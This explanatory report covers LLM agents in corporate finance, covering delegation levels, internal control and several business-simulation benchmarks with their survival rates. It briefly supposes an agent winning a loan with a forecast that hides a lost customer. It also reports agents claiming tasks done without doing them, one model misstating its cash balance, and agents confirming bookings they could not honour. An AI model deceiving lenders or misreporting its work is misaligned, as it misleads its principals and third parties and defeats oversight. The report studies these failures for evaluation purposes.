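# LLM agents in corporate finance: how they are tested, what simulated survival rates show, and what safeguards their use requires

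## What a finance agent decides, and what it means to trust it

An LLM agent in corporate finance is software that does part of a company's own financial work, such as forecasting cash, paying suppliers or arranging a loan, and uses a large language model (LLM) to choose the steps. An LLM is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop and lets it look things up and take actions. *PwC, OpenAI Prep AI Treasury Agents* (Crosdale, 2026) reported that the accounting firm PwC and the AI developer OpenAI were bringing such agents to finance departments for planning, forecasting, reporting, procurement, payments, treasury and tax. The agents do the work and PwC's employees supervise it.

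Whether a company should trust an agent with a decision depends a good deal on how easily a mistake can be undone. A wrong forecast does little harm if someone corrects it soon, while a loan on bad terms can bind the company for years.

### The work of a finance department

A chief financial officer (CFO) is responsible for a company's finances as a whole, while the treasury team manages its cash from day to day. The team's first concern is liquidity, the cash the company can use now to pay what it owes. A profitable company can still run short if, for example, it has sold $1 million of goods on 90 days' credit and must pay wages on Friday. According to Swift, the network through which banks exchange payment messages, a treasurer's duties include making sure that payments go out and come in on time, managing relations with banks, and finding money for growth. Much of this work depends on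 a cash forecast. According to AccountingTools' *Treasury functions*, the treasury staff build the forecast from the accounting records, the budget, board minutes (for dividends) and sometimes information from the chief executive (for planned acquisitions). The company then uses it to decide whether to seek outside funding.

Somebody must also approve payments, which means checking that the invoice is genuine, that the goods arrived and that the bank account belongs to the supplier. The CFO divides a budget among competing departments. At the end of each month or quarter, the accountants close the books. They reconcile the period's records with one another, add costs not yet billed (accruals), and produce accurate financial statements. Everyone else works from partial figures until they finish.

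A company that needs outside money can borrow it (debt) or sell shares in itself (equity). The company must repay debt with interest by a set date, which puts pressure on its cash in later months. Equity needs no repayment, but the existing owners then own a smaller share of the company.

Timing makes these decisions difficult. Suppose a firm has $3 million in the bank and spends $250,000 a month more than it earns, so its cash will last 3,000,000 ÷ 250,000 = 12 months. If new funding can take up to six months to arrive, the firm must ask for it by month six, when it still has $1.5 million and nothing looks urgent.

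The real deadline is earlier still. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces EnterpriseArena, a simulated company in which a request for funds may fail outright. A successful request brings in 70 to 100 per cent of the sum requested, and the money takes one to six months to arrive, with each delay equally likely. Under those rules, if the firm in the example waited until month nine to ask, it would have only an even chance of receiving the money by month 12, even if investors agreed. To be sure of $3 million from a successful request, it would have to ask for about $4.3 million. After a refusal in month six, money from a second request would arrive too late if it took the full six months.

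Out-of-date books make the problem worse. Suppose the firm's true monthly shortfall is $300,000, but nobody has closed the books recently enough to see it. The cash then lasts ten months, and the last safe month to ask for funding was month four.

### From language model to agent

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information and media, describes agents by their common features: some ability to plan, decide and act independently, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. Its simple agent consists of a model, written instructions, a memory, a set of tools, controls on what the agent may do and a log of what it did. Everything in that list except the model is part of what engineers call the harness, the software that surrounds the model and runs it in a loop.

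When a treasurer asks an agent to prepare Friday's supplier payments, the harness sends the model its instructions, the treasurer's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text that names a tool, such as a search for unpaid invoices. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. The next reply may request the bank balance, and the one after that may point out that one invoice has a new account number. This continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it. The model produces only text and never operates the bank account itself. The harness turns some of that text into actions, so a company can build in a spending limit or an approval gate (a point at which an action stops until an authorised person accepts it) there, and the model's output cannot override them.

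*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that any evaluation of an agent tests the harness and the model together. Anthropic found that harness design substantially affected how well coding agents performed over long tasks. *Scaling Managed Agents*, also from Anthropic, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could process at once. Engineers added resets to the harness to correct this, but such a workaround can become outdated when a better model arrives. A company that puts the model from a published test in its own harness has a different agent, and the test result may not carry over.

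A second warning in Anthropic's guide is that an agent's claim to have completed a task doesn't prove that it did. An agent that books flights may say it has booked one, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Likewise, the evidence that a payment agent has made a payment is the bank's record.

Finance departments automated much of their work long before language models. A typical rule pays an invoice on its due date if the amount matches the purchase order and the warehouse has confirmed delivery. Robotic process automation, in which software works through screens as a clerk would, follows similar rules. COSO, a committee of five accounting and auditing associations, publishes the best-known guidance on internal control. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) contrasts these older bots, which follow static logic, with generative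 AI, which includes LLMs and is probabilistic. Generative AI can sound confident when it is wrong, and its behaviour can change when a vendor updates the model. COSO therefore wants companies to treat the technology's outputs as claims that someone must still validate.

A fixed rule fails the same way every time, and an auditor can read it, but it can't handle an email such as "please use our new bank account from May". An LLM can act on that email, which is useful if the supplier wrote it but loses the company money if a thief did. IMDA points out that most agents inside companies are hybrids, with fixed rules that leave the agent some freedom to choose.

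### Five levels of delegation

How much an agent may do alone is its delegation level. Five levels cover the range.

| Level | What the agent may do | A finance task at this level | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommend | Warn the treasurer that cash will fall below the company's minimum in March | Decide and act |
| Prepare | Draft the work without carrying it out | Draft the accruals for the month-end close | Check, correct and post the entries |
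| Act after approval | Carry out an action once an authorised person accepts it | Send a batch of supplier payments that the treasurer has released | Accept or refuse at the approval gate |
| Act within limits | Act alone inside fixed bounds | Move up to $50,000 a day between the company's own accounts | Set the bounds, handle exceptions, read the log |
| Act freely | Choose and carry out actions without prior approval | Decide when to borrow and how much, and draw the loan | Review the results afterwards |

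Other scales divide the range differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA has four degrees of human involvement. In one, the agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a preset amount. That example fits two rows of the table, since the agent acts within limits below that amount and after approval above it. So it makes more sense to assign a level to each kind of action than to the agent as a whole.

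A company can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from judging its skill. Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil base their scheme on this distinction in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). They first assess what an agent can do, which sets an upper limit, and then decide what it may do, given the possible damage, whether anyone can undo the action, and who is accountable for it. They compare this with how organisations treat employees. An experienced clerk may be able to wire $2 million and still need a second signature. A less capable system can also act freely if its task is narrow enough. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay in the lower three of their five levels, where people do the work, take the decisions or supervise the agent's actions.

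*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026), a synthesis of evidence on delegation, offers a way to decide how far a task should move up the table. It proposes that delegation should rise only as far as people can verify the decision, reverse it and limit its effects, relative to what is at stake. Draft accruals do well on all three. An accountant can check them against invoices and reverse them the following month. A share issue does badly because the company cannot simply take the shares back.

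A higher level also requires more evidence, even when the model stays the same. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) gives an example from bank lending. An agent that summarises an applicant's file leaves the decision to a person, but the same agent with authority to refuse the loan must keep records good enough for the bank to explain and audit the refusal. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), however, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs and give little indication of how much authority it should have.

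### Survival rates, internal control and assurance

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring, so that people can compare one system with another. For financial management over time, the task is usually to keep a simulated company alive. One complete attempt by one agent is a run, and the length of simulated time the agent must manage is the horizon. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the company never runs out of cash before the simulation ends:

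survival rate = runs that reach the end of the horizon without running out of cash ÷ all runs

If seven out of ten runs reach the end of the simulation, the survival rate is 70 per cent. A run that fails in the last month counts the same as one that fails in the second month. Testers need several runs because the same agent can behave differently each time, and the simulated events often differ too.

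A survival rate means little unless the reader knows how long the simulation runs. An agent with a constant 1 per cent chance of running out of cash in any month would survive one year in about 89 per cent of runs (0.99¹²) and eleven years in about 27 per cent (0.99¹³²). It also helps to compare the agent with a rule-based baseline, a fixed policy with no language model, in the same simulation. A survival rate of 70 per cent looks poor if the rule "borrow whenever cash falls below six months of spending" survives in 95 per cent of runs.

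Companies rely on internal control, as well as able staff, to keep their finances in order. Internal control means the procedures by which a company prevents or detects errors and fraud. COSO defines it more broadly, as a process run by the board, managers and other staff that gives "reasonable assurance" that the organisation will meet its objectives for operations, reporting and legal compliance. COSO adds that no such process can give absolute assurance. One common procedure is segregation of duties, the rule that no single person or system may request, approve and carry out the same transaction. An agent that can add a supplier, approve its invoice and send the money breaks that rule no matter how well it performs.

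Assurance for an agent is the evidence and checks behind an organisation's confidence that the agent is fit for a stated use. The stated use matters because a treasurer can learn almost nothing about how well an agent handles borrowing from evidence that it drafts accruals well. Engineers sometimes set out such evidence in a safety case, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe as containing the objectives a system must meet, an argument that it meets them, the supporting evidence and the scope within which the argument holds. A survival rate could be one piece of that evidence.

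### Ability, conduct and recovery

People who ask whether a finance agent is ready tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether it can do the work, whether it behaves properly while doing it, and whether the company would notice and recover if it failed.

A survival rate measures an agent's ability but may not reflect its conduct. Suppose the agent at the firm with 12 months of cash secures a loan in month five by sending the bank a forecast that leaves out the loss of a large customer. The company survives, and the run counts as a success. The score won't reflect the deception unless the testers also check what the agent told the bank. An agent can also report honestly and respect every limit but still let the cash run out.

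How well a company recovers from an agent's mistake depends mostly on the company itself. COSO gives the example of an accounting team that used generative AI to record expected expenses from the pattern of past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the system missed the change and did not record a monthly accrual. The team found the omission at month-end, when it compared actual figures with expected ones. The mistake only delayed the close and required an adjustment to the next month's books. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and a controller's review at each close.

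Good recovery of this sort can make up for middling ability if the work is reversible and the check comes soon enough. Errors in cash forecasts are harder to catch in time. In another of COSO's examples, a planning team's AI model took payment terms from an outdated customer contract, which skewed the company's liquidity projections. If the customer has 90 days to pay and the forecast assumes 30, the bank balance may not reveal the mistake until the money fails to arrive. By then, it may be too late for a firm that needs six months to raise funds. COSO's remedy is an earlier check that requires every forecast to draw its payment terms from a current, vetted store of contracts before it runs.

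## The simulated finance chief: how EnterpriseArena works and what it found

The funding delays in the earlier example come from EnterpriseArena, a benchmark in which an LLM agent plays the CFO of a small consumer lender for up to 11 simulated years. Han and colleagues published it in March 2026 with results for 11 models and two experienced finance professionals. They report that the agents kept the company from running out of cash in 16 per cent of runs, while both professionals succeeded.

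### The company and its monthly turn

The lender starts with $15 million in cash, no debt and 5,000 borrowers with an average loan of $10,000, which implies about $50 million in outstanding loans. The bank balance alone can mislead a manager, because each new loan uses cash at once and the borrower repays it with interest over the following months or years. Fast growth therefore drains cash. A lender that makes few new loans can see its balance rise for a while as old loans are repaid, even though its business is shrinking.

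The simulation has 132 monthly turns. In each turn, the agent can make up to 20 tool calls to check the bank balance, open financial documents such as the cash flow statement, look up market data, or calculate a cash forecast. It must end the month with exactly one action: close the books, request funding from investors, or pass. It can't request funding and close the books in the same month.

The harness clears the conversation at the end of every month, and only a notepad carries over. The agent sees its five most recent notes at the start of the next turn and can search older ones without using up its tool allowance. If it doesn't write down a worrying fall in cash, it may not take it into account the next month. The agent's main aim, according to its instructions, is to keep cash positive at all times, but it isn't required to use any tools.

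Han and colleagues adapted the company's opening documents from a PayPal annual report. The interest rates, share prices and economic statistics are real but anonymised monthly figures from January 2015 to December 2025. Every month the simulator adds random noise to the company's profit margins, its customer growth and the share of payments due that it collects. That share centres on 97 per cent and never falls below 85 per cent.

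The paper gives two accounts of the wider economy. The text describes a model that moves between expansion, neutral and recession phases, but the parameter table lists a fixed 132-month path. If the table is right, every run takes place in the same economy, and only the company's results and its luck with investors vary. Survival rates would then reflect a single economic history, and a developer could tune an agent to that history by running the simulation enough times.

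### How the company raises money

When the agent asks to sell shares, the simulator decides at random whether the request succeeds:

probability of success = market odds × 0.75ⁿ

Here n is the number of earlier successful share sales. The market odds depend on the VIX, an index of how much movement investors expect in American share prices. The factor of 0.75 represents investors' growing reluctance with each round.

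Suppose the agent asks for $10 million in equity after two successful rounds, when the market odds are 0.6. The request succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.75² = 0.34. If it does, the company receives 85 per cent of the sum on average, or $8.5 million. Because about two in three such requests bring in nothing, the average across all of them is $2.9 million.

A refusal also loses the company time, because the agent learns the outcome only after one to six months. *Procedural Graphs* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which later retested the benchmark, reports that the company may have only one request pending at a time. If each request has a 34 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is about 71 per cent. An agent that needs all three attempts waits ten and a half months on average.

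The equity formula does not depend on the size of the request, so a few large requests work better than many small ones. One successful request for $20 million reduces the next request's chances to 75 per cent of the market odds, while two successful requests for $10 million each reduce them to 56 per cent and use up two months' actions. Lu and colleagues describe a cap on what a single request can raise, based on the economy and the company's health, that would limit this strategy.

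For loans, the market odds follow interest rates, and the simulator multiplies them by a penalty for existing debt:

debt multiplier = max(0, 1 − 1.5 × max(0, L − 0.5))

L is the company's debt divided by its equity. A ratio of up to 0.5 carries no penalty. At 0.9 the chance of a loan falls to 40 per cent of the market odds, and at about 1.17 it reaches zero. An agent that borrows heavily while credit is easy may therefore be unable to borrow later.

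The interest rate starts from the yields on two-year government bonds and corporate bonds. The simulator adds five percentage points for each full point of L above 0.5, so a company with an L of 0.9 pays two points more. The paper contradicts itself about when the agent knows this rate. In the text, the rate depends on market conditions when the money arrives, so the agent cannot know it in advance, but in the accompanying table, the agent sees the rate when it requests the loan. If the text is correct, borrowing carries the risk that rates rise before the money arrives, which gives a cautious agent some reason to prefer equity.

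### What the score rewards

A run ends with a score of zero as soon as cash falls below zero. For a company that survives, the score is an estimate of its value at the end:

score = 5 × revenue in the last 12 months + cash − $5,000 × number of tool calls

The multiple of five reflects typical valuations of financial technology firms. The charge for tools represents the staff time needed to gather information. It is small for an agent that looks things up occasionally, but an agent that used all 20 calls every month would lose $13.2 million.

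The formula has no term for debt. If an agent borrows $50 million near the end of the simulation and leaves it in the bank, the score rises by about $50 million, although the company owes all of it. The two human experts scored an average of $152.2 million, and about 90 per cent of that was cash. On average, their companies ended with $136.7 million in the bank after raising $207.1 million from investors and lenders. The score therefore measures success at raising and keeping cash much more than success at building a lending business. The survival rate is cruder but easier to interpret.

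### Eleven models and two people

Han and colleagues tested three closed models, which their developers sell access to, and eight open models, which anyone can download. The table gives each model's averages across its runs.

| CFO | Survival rate | Months survived | Capital raised ($m) | Months spent closing the books | Months passed | Score ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | 100% | 131 | 207.1 | 94.3% | 2.3% | 152.2 |
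| Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba) | 80% | 117 | 92.4 | 28.1% | 58.4% | 78.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 50% | 96 | 61.9 | 10.0% | 82.9% | 26.1 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | 20% | 69 | 73.0 | 9.7% | 82.4% | 29.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 20% | 63 | 31.3 | 26.4% | 69.5% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3-8B (Meta) | 20% | 68 | 26.7 | 17.0% | 60.9% | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | 20% | 69 | 25.9 | 0.0% | 94.8% | 16.0 |
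| Mixtral-8x7B (Mistral AI) | 0% | 50 | 11.4 | 4.2% | 88.9% | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B (Mistral AI) | 0% | 50 | 9.1 | 20.1% | 76.1% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 0% | 43 | 5.5 | 14.6% | 83.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0% | 43 | 1.7 | 0.6% | 99.1% | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | 0% | 38 | 0.0 | 6.9% | 92.5% | 0 |

Five models never reached the end. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the two smallest, did best by far, surviving four of its five runs. It has nine billion parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. The Qwen model with 397 billion parameters survived once, as did Llama-3-8B, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama never survived. Han and colleagues conclude that size doesn't predict performance at this task. The table doesn't suggest that larger models do better, but five runs per model are too few to settle a ranking.

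The "Average" row in the original table gives a survival rate of 26 per cent, but it averages all 12 rows, including the one for people. The average for the 11 models alone is 19 per cent. Gemini's 50 per cent can't come from five runs, which could give 40 or 60 per cent but not 50. The spread of its scores fits exactly two runs, one that survived and one that failed. If so, nine of the models' 52 runs survived, or 17 per cent. The headline figure of 16 per cent matches the other ten models, which had eight survivors in 50 runs.

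A percentage point either way changes little overall, but Gemini's second place would rest on one success. In the retest by Lu and colleagues, the same model survived in only 6 per cent of runs without extra guidance.

The two human experts had worked in company finance for more than eight and more than 14 years. One was a chartered financial analyst who had been a finance manager at technology firms. The other had held management posts at Microsoft and GoDaddy, a web-hosting company. Each completed the simulation independently, using the same tools and actions as the agents. Their two successes show that a competent person can survive the simulation, but not how often finance professionals in general would.

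The experts closed the books almost every month, about 120 times in all, and hardly used the other tools. Qwen3.5-9B closed them about 35 times. Han and colleagues treat closing the books regularly as a main reason the humans succeeded, but among the models it was only loosely related to survival. Claude Haiku 4.5 closed the books in a quarter of its months and survived one of five runs. Mistral-Small did so in a fifth of its months and never survived, while the larger Qwen never closed them and survived once.

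Capital raised separates the models with surviving runs from the rest much more clearly. All six models that raised more than $25 million on average had at least one surviving run, while none of the five that averaged less than $12 million did. Survival itself partly explains this difference, since a company that lasts 11 years has more time to raise money than one that fails in year three.

The human experts also asked for much larger sums. The percentages in the original table imply that each expert made four or five requests and succeeded with about three, while Qwen3.5-9B made about 16 per run and succeeded with about four. By these estimates, a successful request brought in about $69 million for an expert and about $24 million for Qwen3.5-9B. Larger requests are an advantage under the funding rules because they are as likely to succeed as small ones.

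The two experts followed different plans. The spread around their averages implies that one raised about $304 million, half of it in loans, and the other about $110 million, all in equity. The second figure is not far above Qwen3.5-9B's average of $92.4 million. Both experts built a large reserve in the first 20 months and never let cash fall much below its starting level.

According to Han and colleagues, most failures came around months 40 to 60, when outside conditions turned from good to bad. The details suggest two danger points, one of them before month 40. Llama-3.3-70B lasted 38 months on average, with a standard deviation of 11. Four failures in month 33 and one in month 58 would produce those figures. The two failures that Han and colleagues describe at length happened just after month 33 and in month 59. Lu and colleagues place crises in months 32 and 59 of the simulator they used.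 An agent that started preparing in month 30 would have been too late for the first crisis unless its funding came quickly.

### How GPT-5.4 ran out of money

GPT-5.4 began well, making nine tool calls in its first turn and reading the company's cash flow statement. Over the previous year, the company's operations had generated only $170,000. It had lent out $65.9 million and received $13.8 million in repayments, a net outflow of $52.1 million. The model wrote that survival depended on slowing growth or raising capital soon.

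GPT-5.4 then ran a 12-month cash forecast. The forecasting tool assumed by default that the company lent at 6 per cent. GPT-5.4 had just looked up market rates far below that and noted the mismatch, but it did not change the assumption. The forecast showed cash rising from $15 million to $30.6 million, and the model concluded that the company had no immediate need for funds.

GPT-5.4 passed in each of the next 26 months. It made 11 tool calls in that period and none in 15 of the months. At first this seemed justified, since cash rose to $40.3 million in month 24, but by month 27 cash had dropped to $34.4 million. GPT-5.4 made no checks that month, reasoned from the previous month's balance of $37.4 million, and concluded that there was "no survival risk".

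Cash fell to $1.9 million in month 34, then recovered to about $15 million by month 52. The narrow escape did not change the agent's behaviour. In month 54, with $13.9 million left, it chose to make no tool calls because the recent trend looked steady. In month 57 it described cash as healthy at $10.66 million when the true balance was $6.3 million. A month later it gave the balance as $6.3 million, but only $550,000 remained. The company ended month 59 with a shortfall of $4.65 million.

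By month 57, an accurate reading would probably not have saved the company. Even if investors had agreed, the money would have had only a one-in-three chance of arriving within two months. In month 54, it would have had a five-in-six chance of arriving within five months.

Han and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of engagement rather than poor judgement. But poor judgement seems to have played a part in the first month, when the agent had the right diagnosis and abandoned it for a forecast based on an assumption it had reason to doubt. The harness may have contributed to what followed. It wiped the conversation every month, so an agent that did not check the bank had to rely on whatever figures were in its notes and the monthly summary.

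GPT-5.4 did almost nothing, so its run also shows roughly what happens to the lender if nobody manages it. Cash builds up for two years as the loan book shrinks, nearly runs out in the third year, recovers, and is gone by the end of the fifth. Han and colleagues write that most agents' cash stayed near the initial $15 million, but their table lists average peaks of at least $38 million for every model, including the Llama model that raised nothing. Many of the agents therefore had enough cash for a long period that fundraising looked unnecessary. Qwen3.5-9B also judged the risk low in its first turn, but it made its first funding request by month three, reasoning that the loan portfolio was shrinking and needed to grow.

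### How Qwen3.5-397B ran out of money

The larger Qwen model was active but still failed. Over 33 months it ran about 45 cash forecasts and looked up market data about as often, but it checked the bank balance only nine times and never opened the company's financial documents or closed the books.

In its first turn, the agent correctly observed that new loans use cash immediately while interest arrives a month later. A forecast at the default lending rate of 6 per cent then showed little risk. From month one to month 17, the agent repeated the same routine of checking market data and then running a forecast. In month three it compared growth rates of 0.89, 2 and 3 per cent a month, and afterwards it switched mainly between the lower two. It requested no funding.

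In month 18 the larger Qwen settled on growth of 3 per cent, and it confirmed the choice with further forecasts in later months. Meanwhile, the actual loan portfolio shrank from $29.3 million to $28.3 million and then to $27.5 million. None of the three monthly actions sets the rate at which the company lends, and GPT-5.4 noted in its own run that it had no direct control over growth. The larger Qwen's 3 per cent seems to have been just an input to the forecasting tool, with no effect on the company. Comparing the forecast with the books would have revealed the gap in the first month. The agent did not check the bank balance between months 18 and 24.

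Cash then began to fall steadily. The agent ran three more forecasts in month 30 and four in month 31, when it lowered its assumed growth to zero. It asked for emergency funding in month 33, with $261,000 left. Any funding would take at least a month to arrive, and the company failed while waiting.

A treasurer may find this failure harder to spot than GPT-5.4's. In a log of the larger Qwen's work, they would see regular analysis, several scenarios and close attention to interest rates, but no comparison between the forecasts and what had happened to the company. The number of checks an agent makes is thus a poor sign of care. DeepSeek-V3.1 used more tools per month than any other model in the table, 4.8 on average, and never survived.

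### The revised version and later models

Han and colleagues list several limits of their work. The simulator's random noise may not capture extreme events or irrational human behaviour. Funding always arrives within six months of a successful request, so the agents never face a years-long funding drought or a complete market freeze. The agent also works alone, whereas a real CFO answers to a board and relies on department heads. Han and colleagues see the results as a way to diagnose weaknesses, and warn that readers could mistake a strong result for evidence that an agent is ready for use in a real company. They also warn that developers could overfit agents to the simulator.

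The revised paper extends the tests to 23 models and four agent frameworks (different harness designs). Survival was 15.4 per cent, close to the earlier figure, and larger models again did not reliably beat smaller ones. The paper now describes failures that "cascade" across observation, the timing of actions and the size of funding requests. The March cases show how one failure leads to the next. GPT-5.4 lost track of its cash, so it did not ask for money. The larger Qwen detected the danger only when its cash was almost gone, too late for any funding it requested to arrive in time.

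The two overall rates are similar, but each combines results from very different systems, so they give little reason to expect any particular agent to survive about 15 per cent of the time. In March, the survival rates of individual models ranged from zero to 80 per cent, each with a wide margin of uncertainty.

The simulator may also have changed. Lu and colleagues, who cite the revised paper, describe three crises that the agent doesn't know about in advance, in months 32, 59 and 112. Loan repayment rates fall to 90, 60 and 40 per cent in these crises. Under the March parameters, the share of payments collected never falls below 85 per cent. Survival rates from the two versions may therefore not be comparable, even for the same model.

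Stronger models have come out since the March tests. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, names Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon among the world's most advanced models in December 2026. The March results include none of them, and the only Claude model tested was from Anthropic's smaller Haiku line. The low survival rates are therefore evidence about agents built on early-2026 models in one fairly plain harness, and newer agents could survive more often. But a company can't assume that a newer model would do well as the lender's CFO just because it is better at other work, since GPT-5.4 could read a cash flow statement correctly and still fail to act on it.

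## Other simulated companies, and the fixed rules that often beat the agents

EnterpriseArena's low survival rates could reflect one unusual simulator rather than a general weakness of LLM agents. In most other business simulations, the agent can't raise money from investors. It starts with a fixed sum and then has to fund itself from what it earns by setting prices, buying inventory and serving customers. Several of these simulations include a rule-based baseline.

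### A software start-up with $1 million

In June 2026 Chen, Narasimhan and Liu of Princeton University released *CEO-BENCH*, a test in which an agent runs a small software company for 500 simulated days. The company sells subscriptions and begins with $1 million and no customers. The agent decides on prices, advertising, product development, computing capacity, customer support and the terms for large clients. It has 34 tools and can write programs that combine them or search 19 tables of company records. A run ends in bankruptcy if cash falls below zero. Otherwise the score is the company's cash on the last day. The simulation leaves out fundraising, so an agent that overspends can't borrow to cover the shortfall.

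Each simulated customer has a maximum price and expects a certain quality in return. The agent can't see either and has to infer them from cancellations, support tickets and social media posts. Competitors raise those expectations from time to time. Growth also uses up cash, because the company pays for advertising and development upfront but collects subscriptions month by month. In the most successful run by any agent, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 and later grew to $12.6 million.

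Chen and colleagues tested 16 models three times each. All 48 runs used the same random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events, so the results cover only one version of the market. The table lists ten of the models and the baseline.

| Manager | Bankruptcies in three runs | Cash at the end of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | none (one run) | $15.76 million |
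| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.63 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.31 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.40 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | $75,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | $71,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 0 | $44,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | bankrupt |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3 | bankrupt |

Across all 16 models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy, a survival rate of 48 per cent. Agents that survived more often did not always make more money. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 survived every run, but all nine of their companies ended with less cash than they started with. Fable 5 survived only two of its three runs, yet its best company finished with about 35 times as much cash as Qwen's best.

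The best-run figures make the riskier agents look better than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies failed around day 190. An owner who hands a real company to an agent gets only one run, so they can't choose the best of three.

A large final balance doesn't necessarily mean a healthy company. Two of the three agents that made money ended with no customers. In its best run, Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base early but had lost all of it by the middle of the simulation, and GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers by day 420. This made sense under the scoring rule, since a customer is worth nothing on the last day. Only Fable 5 kept its customers into the final week.

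The cash forecasts are the part of CEO-Bench closest to a treasurer's work. Every simulated week, the agent had to predict its cash balance four weeks ahead. Chen and colleagues compared five models' predictions from the first month with the actual balances. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run. Better forecasting could plausibly have kept the stronger companies alive, but a comparison of five models from the two ends of the ranking can't establish that it did.

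The better agents also built their forecasts from the company's own records. On day 231, Opus 4.8 grouped customers by plan and join date, then measured how many in each group had just renewed. It found that 97 per cent of early customers on one plan had stayed, while all 10,613 later customers on another had left. It applied these rates to the bills due the following week and predicted about $142,000 in income, or $90,000 if cancellations were worse. In EnterpriseArena, by contrast, GPT-5.4 relied on a default lending rate that it had reason to doubt.

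The results have changed since the first release. On their June 2026 project page, *CEO-Bench*, Chen and colleagues listed GPT-5.5 among the three models that finished above $1 million. In the July revision, GPT-5.5's best completed run ended with $33,000, although it held $6.58 million partway through a run. The June page also reported that one Fable 5 run stopped because the model refused a request, and that Opus 4.8 sometimes replaced it in the other two. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* reported that the fixed rule beat nearly all the agents in the earlier results, and in the revision it beats all of them.

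### How the fixed rule earned $15.76 million

The baseline in CEO-Bench is a simple fixed rule. It sells three plans at $12, $25 and $55 a month and never changes the prices. It targets a single group of customers, spending $6,000 a day on improving the product for them and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to them. Support spending rises with the number of customers. Once a week, the rule adjusts computing capacity by at most one step to keep about 80 per cent of it in use. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops spending on development and advertising. It does no market research, ignores social media and never negotiates with large clients.

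The comparison is not quite fair to the agents, because Chen and colleagues chose this rule by trying 24 versions in the same simulated market that the agents faced, with the same random seed, and keeping the best. Each agent had three attempts and carried nothing over between them. The rule also advertises in whichever channel works best according to the simulator's internal table, which the agents can't see. They have to work out the best channel from sales records.

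These advantages might explain the $3.1 million gap between the rule and Fable 5's best run, but they seem less likely to explain the other models' results. Thirteen of the 16 models never finished a run with more than $1 million, while the rule ended with nearly 16 times its starting cash. Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that a company serving all 26 customer groups could end with $2.2 billion, and the rule reached less than 1 per cent of that. It won because it found one profitable customer group and kept investing in it. Running the rule under fresh random seeds would show how much its result depends on the search.

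### Promising the same equipment twice

*OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, November 2026) has a fairer baseline. It simulates a shop that rents out tents, sleeping bags and other outdoor equipment for 200 days. The agent starts with 3,000 yuan and 27 pieces of equipment. It receives about 1,100 booking requests, serves walk-in customers, and can buy or sell equipment up to a fixed limit. The final score is cash plus the resale value of the equipment, minus what the shop owes, including customers' deposits and payments for future rentals.

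The baseline, called Calendar, stocks 12 products at fixed prices. It accepts a booking only if projections show that the booking will cover its direct costs and that the equipment will be free on those dates. It uses only information also available to the agents. Huang and colleagues ran Calendar and seven models once in each of two simulated worlds, and the table gives the averages.

| Manager | Value added (yuan) | Bookings delivered | Reliability | Compensation paid (yuan) |
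|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.1 Sol | +2,557 | 253.5 | 96% | 241 |
| Calendar (fixed rule) | +1,120 | 156.5 | 92% | 263 |
| GPT 6 Luna | +947 | 206.5 | 94% | 229 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash (Xiaomi) | +736 | 263.0 | 85% | 803 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +636 | 296.5 | 91% | 473 |
| Kimi K3 | +155 | 238.5 | 81% | 987 |
| GLM 5.2 | −231 | 243.5 | 73% | 1,578 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −573 | 294.5 | 79% | 1,324 |

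Reliability is the share of bookings that the shop honoured, excluding those that customers cancelled. None of the 14 companies became insolvent, so every model had a survival rate of 100 per cent. Only GPT 6.1 Sol beat Calendar in both worlds. GPT 6 Luna and MiMo each beat it in one, and the other four models lost to it in both. Each model ran only once in each world, so the order in the middle of the table could easily change.

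Calendar delivered fewer bookings than any of the agents. DeepSeek delivered almost twice as many as Calendar but lost money, partly because it repeatedly confirmed bookings it couldn't fulfill. A returned tent has to be cleaned and is ready the next day at the earliest. The shop's software doesn't check that equipment will be available before the agent confirms a booking, so the agent has to check.

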